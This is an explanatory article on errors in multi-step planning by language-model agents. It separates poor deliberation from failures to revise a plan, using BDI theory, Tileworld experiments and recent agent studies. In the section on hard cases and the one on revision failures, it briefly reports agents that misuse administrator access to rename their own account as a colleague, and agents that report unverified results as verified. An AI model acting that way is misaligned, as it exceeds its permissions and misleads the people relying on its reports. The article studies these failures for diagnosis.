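# Locating errors in multi-step planning by language-model agents: poor deliberation and failure to revise plans

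## What does it mean for a language-model agent to plan?

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes some text, the software carries out any action the text calls for (such as a web search, a file edit, or a payment) and returns the result, and the model writes again until the task ends. A long task can fail because the agent chose badly among the options it considered, or because it chose sensibly but kept to its choice after new information had undermined it. These failures need different fixes, since weighing options better does not help an agent that never reconsiders its choices. Philosophers of action and designers of software agents worked out this distinction in the 1980s and 1990s, starting from the question of what a plan does for an agent.

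In an invented example, a user asks a travel-booking agent to get her from Lisbon to Vienna at a reasonable price for a meeting at nine on Thursday morning. The agent writes that it will fly her out on Wednesday, arrange a car from the airport and then pay. It searches for flights and finds a direct one for €260 and one through Frankfurt for €170. It picks the Frankfurt flight and places a 24-hour hold on it. The airline confirms the hold and gives an arrival time of 21:50. The agent reserves a car for 22:15, then opens the airline's payment page, which carries a notice that ground staff at Frankfurt will strike on Wednesday. The agent pays. On Wednesday the airline cancels the flight, and the user misses her meeting.

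That run has five steps. A step is one turn of the loop, usually some reasoning, an action and the observation that follows, meaning whatever the tool or website returned. The full record of the run, from the user's request to the last result, is the trajectory. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) puts the loop in one line:

(rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | c, hₜ)

At each step, the model takes a fixed prompt c and the history so far hₜ, and produces reasoning r and an action a. The software executes the action and adds the resulting observation to the history. The model's weights don't change between steps, so a plan from step 1 can affect step 5 only through text that is fed back to the model or through software that acts on the plan.

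### Deciding step by step, or planning first

The loop in this form comes from *ReAct* (short for "reasoning" and "acting"), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). They expanded the agent's set of possible actions to include any piece of language. Such a "thought" doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation; it only adds to the context the model uses to choose its next action. Thoughts could break a goal into parts, keep track of progress, or adjust the plan when something went wrong. Using Google's PaLM-540B model and one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method outperformed systems trained with imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Researchers dispute why it worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close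 similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions as such.

A ReAct agent may write a plan, but the design doesn't require it to write one or to follow one it has written. In a plan-then-execute design, the model first writes the whole list of steps, and a separate executor then works through them. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), the executor can be anything from a simple program loop to a full ReAct agent that receives one step of the plan as its goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: ReAct adapts to each result but is short-sighted and can get stuck in loops, while a complete plan takes fewer resources to carry out but is brittle if an early step fails. Many builders therefore combine the two by having the agent write a plan and then run a ReAct loop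 for each step.

The strike notice would cause trouble for either design. Many plan-then-execute systems replan when a step fails, but here the payment page worked, so no step failed. In a ReAct agent, the model does receive the notice and can change any part of the plan. But its next intended step is payment, and nothing in the loop makes it check whether the choice of flight is still the right one.

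### What plans do for a limited agent

The philosopher Bratman (1987) asked why agents form intentions about the future, such as settling on Sunday's flight now when they could decide on Sunday. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so an agent that left every decision to the moment of action would often decide badly or late. Agents also need to coordinate with other people and among their own activities, which they can do only if they treat some matters as settled.

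His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having formed this intention, he must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions also rule out options. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he already plans to meet a friend that afternoon, so he excludes it before comparing prices. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. A settled plan also supports other reasoning, since he can assume that he will be in San Francisco on Sunday night and arrange other things on that basis. A plan or part of a plan that supports other reasoning in this way is a commitment. In the travel run, the Frankfurt flight became a commitment at step 2, and the 22:15 car depends on it.

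Plans of this kind are partial. They fix an end and leave the means for later, or fix some hours of the day and leave others unscheduled. Agents cannot foresee enough for detailed plans about the distant future to be worth making, and a partial plan also keeps more options open. Someone who means to spend all her cash at lunch cannot also plan to pay cash for a book, but she can plan to buy the book and decide later to use a credit card. The agent must still fill in each detail by the time it is needed. Bratman calls a plan that lacks the necessary means "means-end incoherent".

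Plans also need to be fairly stable. If an agent reopened every choice whenever it learned something, its plans would no longer narrow its deliberation, and neither it nor anyone else could rely on them when making further plans. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs, which suggests that it should lapse once those beliefs turn out wrong. Bratman objects that this ignores the effort of reopening a choice, since the agent usually has to work through again the other arrangements it has made around that choice. So it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reflection.

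A language-model agent can reread its whole history in seconds, so it may have less need than a person to limit deliberation by keeping to a plan. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts that an agent needs no separate mechanism for limiting deliberation when deliberating takes little enough time and computation, but argues that this is rarely true of open-ended planning. The need for coordination seems a stronger reason for these agents to keep to their plans. Faster hardware doesn't change the fact that a car is already reserved for 22:15, or that the user has told a colleague when she will land.

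### The 1988 architecture

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. The design has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes, which are plans it knows about but has not adopted. Designs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs. Several processes operate on the stores, and the travel run can show what each would do.

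The means-end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in. Given "fly to Vienna on Wednesday", it proposes the available flights. It may run early or late, but it must run before the lack of means makes the plan incoherent. The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world, whether or not those options serve an existing plan. They include ways to avoid a threat. When the strike notice appears, the opportunity analyser would propose the direct flight.

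The compatibility filter then checks every proposed option against the agent's existing plans. The direct flight is incompatible with the planned Frankfurt one, so the filter discards it by default. To save effort, the filter has to use much less computation than full deliberation, and Bratman and colleagues accept that it will therefore make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let incompatible options through, or "clogged" and block compatible ones.

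A filter alone would make the agent rigid, so a filter override runs alongside it. The override is a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. For a travel agent, a sensible condition might be any warning that a leg of the journey may not run. If the direct flight meets such a condition, the agent reconsiders the Frankfurt booking and deliberates over both options.

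During deliberation, the agent weighs the options that reach this stage and forms new intentions, which become part of its plans. The override only ensures that the agent compares a new option with its existing choice, and it may well keep that choice. With a very sensitive override, the agent wastes effort on comparisons that change nothing, while with an insensitive one it misses changes that matter. The 1988 paper sorts the possible outcomes into a table of situations but does not specify what the override conditions should be. Later researchers built bold and cautious agents to find out how sensitive those conditions should be in different environments.

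In a system built this way, an engineer could look up whether the override had fired. Most language-model agents offer no such record, because one model call performs all five processes and outputs only a paragraph of reasoning and an action. If the direct flight never appears in that paragraph, the model may have failed to generate the option, or it may have dismissed it without writing about it. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) reviewed 42 modern systems against ten older architectures and listed combinations of features that none of them had yet put together. One was persistent intention coupled to conditions for reconsideration and to control over the agent's method.

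### Reopening a choice and repairing the plan

Cariani distinguishes the question of when an agent should reconsider a settled intention from the question of how it should revise the rest of its plan if it then chooses differently. In his example, someone has train tickets and a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. She reconsiders when she thinks again about the trip, even if she still decides to go to New York. If she chooses the concert, she also has to revise the rest of her plan, because she no longer needs the New York hotel.

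An agent can therefore get the first part right and fail at the second. Suppose the travel agent had read the strike notice, compared the flights again and bought the direct one, but left the car booked for 22:15. If the direct flight landed at 16:00, the user would have waited six hours for the car, or paid for it without using it.

A language-model agent has an intention, in the functional sense, if something in the system settles a choice, shapes which options the agent considers later, and resists reconsideration. This does not imply that the system is conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether human intentions are a distinct kind of mental state or just combinations of beliefs and desires, but Cariani points out that the answer makes little difference to someone designing an artificial agent. The functional role is enough reason to treat intentions separately from beliefs and desires.

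### Where the plan resides

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) explains that in most older BDI systems, plans were ready-made sequences of actions, and an agent adopted an intention by selecting one to execute. A language model writes its own plan, which can be held in several places and influences the agent's actions more in some than in others.

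The simplest place to keep a plan is the context, the text that the model receives at each step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents follow a plan kept there. A model wrote a plan, and an ordinary ReAct loop then ran with the plan in the context. On ALFWorld, the runs carried out the planned steps in order only 27% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24% with Qwen3.6-35B and 22% with Gemma-4-26B. The figures ranged from 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 42% to 68% on the web tasks of WebArena. Runs followed longer plans less often. These numbers need some care, because a run that dropped a step for a good reason counts as a departure, and two human annotators who judged a sample of the runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They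 still show that a plan in the context can guide a model without binding it to the planned steps.

An agent may also lose its plan during a long run, when the software has to summarise or delete old messages to stay within the context limit. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested keeping the plan in context, using Llama-3.1-70B on ALFWorld, and found that it did not help. Success was 57% with the full history, 22% when the software kept only the system prompt and the last four messages, and 21% when it kept the plan as well. The surviving records were insufficient to calculate error bars, but the result is plausible because a plan is of little use to an agent that has lost track of which parts it has done.

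Some developers store the plan in a file. Anthropic describes a system for building applications in which one agent expands a short request into a specification, a second writes the code and a third tests it, with the agents communicating through files. An earlier version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed periodic resets in which the software cleared the context entirely and a fresh agent continued from a document recording the current state and the next steps, so the plan survived only in that file. The planning agent had instructions to keep the specification high-level, because a wrong technical detail would spread into everything built on it. This is Bratman's argument for partial plans, which Anthropic's engineer seems to have reached through practice.

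The surrounding software can also enforce a plan. Oota and colleagues built executors that did this and compared them with leaving the plan in the model's context. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 48% of tasks with the plan only in context and on 56% when software held it to a fixed plan with no replanning. An executor that could revise the remaining steps after each result reached 63%. One that split the task into subgoals for separate workers reached 84%, and one that tried several complete plans and kept the best run reached 92%, though it was allowed more attempts. For Qwen3.6-35B, enforcing a fixed plan raised success only from 54% to 55%. Holding an agent to its plan helps, but for these two models most of the gain came from other features of the executors.

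The last candidate is the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to read upcoming moves from the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. Just before the model acted, the decoder got the next move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It recovered all of the next five moves at best 7% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too rarely to give a reliable reading of the agent's plan. A decoder can also pick up information that the model never uses, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce the planned output. When Arghal and colleagues altered a single layer of the hidden states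 at the positions they had decoded from, the agent's moves did not change. For now, evaluators have to infer an agent's plan mainly from what it wrote and did, and what it wrote may not accurately reflect the computation behind it.

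## How does a failure to deliberate well differ from a failure to revise?

An evaluator who sees only an agent's words and actions can often separate the two failures by checking what information the agent had when it made the choice. Information is available at a step if it is in the history that the model receives at that step. A deliberation failure is a wrong choice that the agent could have avoided by generating more options or weighing them better, using the information already available. A revision failure is a wrong response to information that arrived after the choice. The agent may miss a revision, keeping a plan despite new information that was sufficient reason to change it, or revise needlessly, reopening or changing a plan when the gain is too small to justify doing so.

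Neither definition depends on how the run ends. An agent that books the best flight on offer has chosen well even if fog later closes the airport, and booking without checking the date is a bad choice even if the date turns out to be right.

### One booking task, run twice

In another invented example, a user wants to travel from Paris to Lyon on Friday as cheaply as possible, arriving by 18:00. She asks an agent to book the journey and a hotel within walking distance of where she arrives, and to email her the itinerary. At step 1 the agent searches a travel site. The results list three flights, the cheapest at €140, and below them a direct train for €45 that arrives at 15:00.

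In the first run, the agent compares the three flights at step 2 and holds the cheapest. It books an airport hotel at step 3, pays for the flight at step 4 and emails the itinerary at step 5. The user arrives on time but has paid €95 more than she needed to. Step 2 is a deliberation failure, because the train was in the search results and the agent never compared it with the flights. The search at step 1 was sensible, and steps 3 to 5 correctly carry out a poor plan. The run contains no revision failure, because nothing the agent read after step 2 gave it a new reason to change its choice.

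The agent could also have considered the train and still made the same bad booking through poor deliberation. It might have predicted the result wrongly, by assuming that the train took all day and would arrive after 18:00. Or it might have predicted the result correctly but weighed it wrongly, by preferring a shorter journey when the user had asked for a cheaper one.

In the second run, the agent compares all four options at step 2 and chooses the train. At step 3 it books a hotel by the station. At step 4 it orders the ticket, but the site shows that the train is sold out and offers a later one for €55, arriving at 17:00. At step 5 the agent emails the user an itinerary that still lists the 15:00 train. Steps 1 to 4 are correct given what the agent knew. The error is at step 5, where the agent fails to revise its plan. Better deliberation at step 2 would not have prevented this, because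 the train was the best choice at that point.

Existing labels for agent errors don't always follow this division. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors behind 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They use "decision" for a wrong choice made despite adequate information, and "integration" for an observation that the agent misread or dropped. "Integration" therefore covers both an agent that overlooks the train listing before it has a plan and an agent that overlooks the "sold out" message when it already has a plan to revise.

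### Five points at which a revision can fail

An agent can mishandle the "sold out" message in five ways:

1. It does not notice the news. Its reasoning at step 5 never mentions the message.
2. It does not believe the news. It writes that the site must be showing an old page.
3. It believes the news but does not reopen the plan. It writes that the train is sold out, then sends the itinerary anyway.
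4. It reopens the plan but makes the wrong choice. It compares the €55 train with waiting for someone to cancel, and decides to wait.
5. It changes one step and leaves the steps that depended on it stale. Suppose the later trains are full as well, so the agent rightly switches to a flight. It then keeps the hotel by the station.

Older agent designs had separate functions for most of this work. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, define an agent by four of them:

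- N : E × ℘(B) → ℘(B) updates the agent's beliefs from the state of the environment.
- M : L → {d, a} decides whether to deliberate (d) or act (a).
- D : L → ℘(I) deliberates and returns a new set of intentions.
- A : L → Ac picks an action.

Here E is the set of environment states, ℘(B) and ℘(I) are the possible sets of beliefs and intentions, L is the set of the agent's internal states (each a pair of beliefs and intentions), and Ac is the set of actions. In the example, a robot called Milou collects potato crisps from rooms A and B for testing and finds the main door to room A closed. N records that the door is closed, M triggers deliberation, D puts room B first, and A sends the robot there. A fault in N would leave the robot unaware or unconvinced that the door is closed. A fault in M would keep it from reconsidering its plan, and a fault in D would lead it to choose badly when it did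 reconsider.

The control loop in Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* also deals with stale steps. The agent checks whether its existing plan is still sound and makes a new one if it isn't. This check runs only after the agent has reconsidered its intentions, so an agent that wrongly skips reconsideration also skips the check.

Language-model agents rarely have these separate functions, but their runs contain similar faults. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, as when a verifier noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68, however, the evidence was already present when the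 error entered, which points to a bad choice with the information in hand rather than a missed revision. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers had no measure of how far human annotators would agree with it.

Disbelief can be hard to spot because an agent may not openly reject new information. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), agents can paraphrase a tool result that contradicts the earlier context so that it seems to agree with it. An agent might turn "sold out" into "in high demand". An agent can also accept one part of an observation and miss another. *KEEPER* (2026), on the text memories that agents keep during long tasks, describes a memory that placed the agent in a bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in a metal pot. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room in its memory but still recorded the substance in the pot.

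The best evidence that agents can accept new information without reconsidering their plans comes from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of question-answering agents that could either keep searching or stop and answer. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-32B stopped and answered on 6% of questions, and the other agents did so on at most 0.4%. Most of the models recognised a relevant paragraph as useful at least 77% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen3-8B overrated further searching, so its persistence may partly reflect poor deliberation. But Qwen2.5-7B kept searching even though it overrated answering immediately. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

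An agent that reopens its plan and decides to wait for a cancellation has failed at deliberation as well as revision, because it had the information to choose correctly at that step. An evaluator should record a missed revision and list the deliberation failure at the same step as its cause. If a tally allows only one label per run, "deliberation failure" is more useful, because the agent did reconsider but weighed its options poorly.

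An agent can also reconsider its plan while keeping the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues found 34 runs in which the agent responded to a problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused a loop, so the loop returned in another form.

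To avoid stale steps, an agent needs to track which parts of its plan depend on others. *DeepRewind* (2026), a system for research agents, keeps a graph of the claims, assumptions, plans and draft passages that depend on each commitment. When evidence undermines a commitment, the system rolls back everything that depends on it. In the booking task, such a graph would link the station hotel to the train.

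### Rosie and the 1988 table

An agent can keep a plan for too long or reopen it too readily. Bratman and colleagues include both errors in a table of what can happen when a new option comes up. They call an agent cautious if it reopens its plan when the new option conflicts with that plan, and bold if it does not.

| Situation | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Reopens the plan and changes it, gaining more than the deliberation cost | Caution pays |
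| 1b | Reopens the plan and changes it, gaining less than the deliberation cost | Needless revision |
| 2 | Reopens the plan and keeps it | Needless revision |
| 3 | Leaves the plan closed, and deliberation would have kept it anyway | Boldness pays |
| 4a | Leaves the plan closed, and a change would have been worth the deliberation | Missed revision |
| 4b | Leaves the plan closed, and a change would have been better but not worth the deliberation | Boldness pays |
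| 5 | Considers an option that is compatible with the plan | No need to reopen anything |

They illustrate the six situations of conflict with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a faulty display. The robot assumes the picture tube has burned out, plans to replace it and brings a new one.

Rosie arrives and finds that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. It reconsiders its plan to replace the tube and turns the contrast up instead, which is so much cheaper than a new tube that reconsidering was clearly worthwhile (1a). In another version, the old tube can be repaired, and Rosie decides to repair it after a complicated comparison. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie would have done better overall to fit the new tube and move on to its next job (1b). If the old tube is likely to fail again soon, Rosie makes the same comparison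 but sticks with replacement, so it gains nothing by deliberating (2).

In the other versions, Rosie finds a spare tube of a different kind at the site and fits the one it brought without comparing them. If the tube it brought is better, Rosie has saved itself the trouble of comparing them (3). If the spare is slightly better, Rosie should have compared them if doing so would have been easy (4a), but was right to go ahead if comparing them would have kept it from important work (4b). Bratman and colleagues therefore see no fault in a well-designed agent that ends up in 4b, even though it takes an option it would have rejected on reflection. An evaluator who finds a better option in a trajectory still has to show that switching would have been worth the effort, which depends on how fast the world changes and how much effort deliberation takes.

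No design can always avoid 1b, 2 and 4a. An agent that deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. Real agents need a rougher rule, and even the best rule will sometimes fail. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, even though this will sometimes waste time. If tubes differ very little, Rosie should probably ignore spares, even though it will sometimes pass up a better one. So a single missed revision doesn't show that an agent has a bad policy.

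The table also leaves out some missed revisions. Bratman and colleagues ask whether the agent's current beliefs and desires would have led it to change the plan. If an agent never noticed the "sold out" message, or didn't believe it, its beliefs gave it no reason to change. A more useful question for language-model agents is what the information in the history gave the agent reason to do, because then failing to act on an overlooked message still counts as a missed revision.

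### Hard cases

Some runs contain both failures. Suppose the agent overlooks the train and places a free hold on the €140 flight. The payment page then adds a €60 baggage fee, and the agent pays. Overlooking the train was a deliberation failure, and paying was a failure to revise, because the new fee gave the agent good reason to reconsider the options. The evaluator can record each failure at the step where it occurred, but it is harder to say which one caused the bad result.

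*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robotic agents carry out laboratory experiments, attributes a failed run to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. If there are two causes, it picks the earlier one that was enough for failure by itself. Under this rule, the missed revision seems to be the cause, since the agent could have dropped the hold at any time before paying. If the agent had bought a non-refundable ticket straight away, the original choice would be the cause. Another rule, picking the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, selects the original choice in both versions. Mixed cases may be common, at least in teams of agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that failures to recover frequently occurred alongside other types of failure.

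An agent may also settle on one interpretation too early. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) defines premature commitment as early settling that prevents useful revision. This could involve either failure. If the evidence at the time left the question open, the agent deliberated badly by closing it. If settling was reasonable but the agent then ignored contrary evidence, it failed to revise. Settling early is sometimes right, since the user may lose a seat on the train if the agent waits. The researchers measure settling by running the same task several times and comparing the model's hidden states at a given step. Similar states may show that the runs have converged, but an evaluator can't tell whether they converged too soon without knowing what evidence was available.

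Failing to seek information is usually a deliberation failure. Suppose the site lists trains on a separate page that the agent never opens. The train's price is then missing from the agent's history, but the agent could still have thought to check. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts an action as unsupported if the agent did not first establish the required evidence, even if the action was permitted and succeeded. Sometimes the instructions are partly at fault. One planning prompt in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) warns the model that information may be missing and tells it to infer whatever is missing, so a planner that guesses wrongly is at least following its instructions. Failing to seek information can also be a revision failure. If the site announces a timetable change after the agent has chosen a train, and the agent doesn't check the new times,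 it has failed to reopen its plan.

If the software deletes an agent's plan from the context and the agent then does something else, this is a memory failure rather than a revision, because no new information led the agent to reconsider. Similarly, if a summary leaves out the "sold out" message, the message is no longer available at later steps, and the error lies in the summary. In the run that *KEEPER* describes, the agent's memory of its location became correct and later became wrong again. An evaluator who looked only at the later step might conclude that the agent had never taken in the correction.

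A slip in execution is also a separate kind of error. If the agent chooses the Friday train but types Saturday's date, it has chosen correctly but failed to carry out its choice. The site will probably send a confirmation with Saturday's date, and if the agent reads this and carries on, it has also failed to revise.

Wang and colleagues describe one run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it deliberated poorly when it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the directory. It then sent its question to somebody else, which may have been a slip. Two observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent failed to revise its plan and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang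 and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename the account.

### The objection from choosing afresh

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual agent as just rerunning its model over a growing text log. One could object that such an agent has no settled plan to revise, since it chooses afresh at every step. When it emails the itinerary after reading "sold out", it makes a wrong choice given the information available at that step, which fits the definition of a deliberation failure. Every failure to revise would then be a deliberation failure.

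A missed revision is a bad choice in this sense, but the term also implies that relevant information changed after the agent first settled the matter and that the earlier plan affected how the agent responded. Suppose an evaluator starts a new run in which the first search already shows the 15:00 train as sold out and the later one at €55. If the model now books the later train, it can weigh these options correctly, and the plan in its history probably caused the original mistake. If it books badly again, the problem is more likely its deliberation. Evaluators can make such comparisons by altering recorded runs.

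This reply does not require a separate module for intentions. If an intention's role is what matters, as Cariani argues, a sentence in the context can act as a plan even though the model rereads it at every step.

Some evidence suggests that the record of past steps affects an agent's later choices in ways that the facts alone do not explain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a planning task. They restored exactly the same situation several times, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66% of the next targets right with a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, against 51% with an uninformative note. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered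 the correct value itself, but left the wrong value in place, the models got 44% right, against 50% with the original history. Both the truthful note and the rewritten history contained the correct value, but it helped only when the history also showed that the error still needed fixing.

These results support the reply only in part. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had produced the histories, so neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 was sticking to a plan of its own. An inherited plan may play the same role as the model's own, but the rewritten history also contained a false statement about what had been done, and a model can rely on a false statement without being committed to a plan. To show that commitment matters, an experiment would have to give the model the same facts with and without its own earlier plan.

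The reply is also weak where deliberation takes little computation. When a single model call both filters and deliberates, an evaluator may be able to show that the agent kept a plan it should have changed, but not whether the agent never reconsidered the plan or reconsidered it and chose wrongly.

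## When should an agent keep, repair or drop its plan?

To call an agent's persistence an error, an evaluator needs a standard for when the agent should have changed its plan. The 1988 table shows the possible downsides of boldness and caution, but not how bold or cautious an agent should be. Later researchers looked for an answer, at first by simulating very simple agents.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

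Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear at random and vanish after a while. The agent only had to reach a hole before it vanished, whereas in the original version it had to push tiles into the holes. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score, so an agent that reached every hole in time would have an effectiveness of 1.

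The agent planned a route to a hole and followed some or all of it before planning again. A cautious agent replanned after every step, another after four steps, and a bold agent only after finishing the whole plan. The researchers also varied how long planning took and how quickly the world changed.

The bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because the others kept stopping to make plans that were no better than the ones they had. The cautious agent did best when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because the bold agent kept walking towards holes that no longer existed. Slower planning favoured the bold agent, since the cautious agent spent time planning at every step.

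Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that made one exception to its rule and replanned if the hole it was heading for disappeared. This agent beat the more cautious ones throughout. It spent no time replanning while its target was still there and wasted no steps on a target that had gone. So what makes an agent reconsider seems to matter more than how often it reconsiders, and a long stretch without reconsideration is not a fault in itself. In the Paris to Lyon booking task, "sold out" is equivalent to the hole disappearing, and even a very bold agent should respond to it.

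The designers of these agents chose the policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge built an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether to deliberate or act. In their version of Tileworld, it deliberates unless

distance to its target < (average distance to any square) / (estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated)

The right-hand side is a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole. Suppose the target is six steps away and the average distance is ten. After one new hole appears, the estimate is ten, so the agent keeps walking. After two, it is five, so the agent deliberates.

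Schut and Wooldridge compared the bold, cautious and adaptive agents when planning took zero, one, two or four time steps. With instant planning, the bold agent did better than the cautious one at rates of change below about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80, and worse at higher rates. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. With slower planning, the adaptive agent was only about as effective as the bold one, but it made far fewer moves.

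Slower planning also made the adaptive agent less committed to its plans, because more could happen while it was planning. It is odd for an agent to replan more readily when replanning takes longer. The general theory behind the rule subtracts a penalty for deliberation, but the Tileworld rule omits it. The agent was also given in advance the rate at which new holes would appear. A language-model agent rarely has a comparable figure for how often prices, web pages or a user's wishes will change.

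### A trigger that costs almost nothing

Cariani objects that the adaptive rule ignores how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones really are. Reopening a plan whenever some alternative is more desirable overall would save the agent no deliberation, because it would have to deliberate to work out overall desirability.

His own proposal is to compare options on single features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. A new option o reopens the plan if, for at least one such feature i,

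dᵢ(o) − dᵢ(current choice) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ scores an option on the feature, and τᵢ is the improvement needed for the agent to reconsider. In Tileworld the features might be a hole's points and its nearness. A hole worth far more points than the current target would make the agent reconsider its plan even if the hole was too far away to be worth chasing, which the agent would then discover by deliberating. A new option is compared only with the agent's current choice for the same decision, so a cheap hotel never makes the agent reconsider its flight.

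The strike notice in the Lisbon to Vienna run shows how this could work. The direct flight cost €90 more than the one through Frankfurt, so price alone would never have made the agent reconsider its plan. But the notice made the Frankfurt flight less likely to run, and bad news about the current choice widens the gap just as a better alternative would. If the features included reliability, the agent would have compared the flights again.

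Ordinary software could run such a check after every tool result, without calling the model. But it would miss the strike if the engineer had listed only price and arrival time. Cariani accepts that features the agent doesn't know about won't trigger reconsideration, since looking for them would take the effort the trigger is meant to save. He leaves the thresholds to the designer and calls for simulations to compare his proposal with the alternatives.

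### A threshold for repairing or replacing a plan

An agent that reopens its plan must decide how much of it to change. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats this as a choice between repairing the damaged part of the plan after a disruption, making a new plan from scratch, and abandoning the goal, for example by handing the task to a person. The table defines the symbols and gives values for an invented example.

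| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of actions left in the plan | 10 |
| d | Depth of the damage: the share of those actions that are broken or depend on a broken one | 0 to 1 |
| cR(d) | Cost of working out a repair | 5d |
| cP | Cost of working out a new plan | 4 |
| Δ(d) | How much less the repaired plan achieves than the best new plan | 3d |
| δR(d) | Amount of change per action if the agent repairs | 0.4d |
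| δP | Amount of change per action if it replans | 0.8 |
| σ | Stability price: the cost of each unit of change to people or agents who rely on the plan | 0 or 0.5 |
| V | Value of completing the best new plan | 20 |
| W | Value of abandoning the goal | 15 |

The three responses have these payoffs:

- Repair: UR(d) = V − Δ(d) − cR(d) − σnδR(d)
- Replan: UP = V − cP − σnδP
- Abandon: UA = W

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of repair over replanning:

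φ(d) = UR(d) − UP = [cP − cR(d)] − Δ(d) + σn[δP − δR(d)]

V cancels out. The first bracket is the planning effort that repair saves, Δ(d) is the quality it gives up, and the last term is the disruption it avoids for everyone who relies on the plan. The agent should repair when φ is positive. As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more planning effort, gives up more quality and changes more of the plan, so φ can only fall. It therefore crosses zero at most once, at a threshold d*. The agent should repair below d* and replan above it.

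With the example values,

φ(d) = 4 − 5d − 3d + 10σ(0.8 − 0.4d) = 4 − 8d + σ(8 − 4d)

If nobody else relies on the plan, σ is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. At σ = 0.5, φ(d) becomes 8 − 10d, and the threshold rises to 0.8. When σ is 1 or more, replanning is never better than repair, however deep the damage. Tewari calls this "stability lock-in".

The option to abandon the goal can change the agent's best choice. At σ = 0, a new plan is worth 20 − 4 = 16, which beats the 15 from abandoning the goal, so the agent replans once the damage d passes 0.5. At σ = 0.5, a new plan is worth only 12, so the agent should never replan. Repair is worth 20 − 10d, which beats abandonment only while d is below 0.5. Beyond that point, the agent should hand the task back. A higher stability penalty σ can therefore lead an agent to give up sooner instead of keeping more of its plan.

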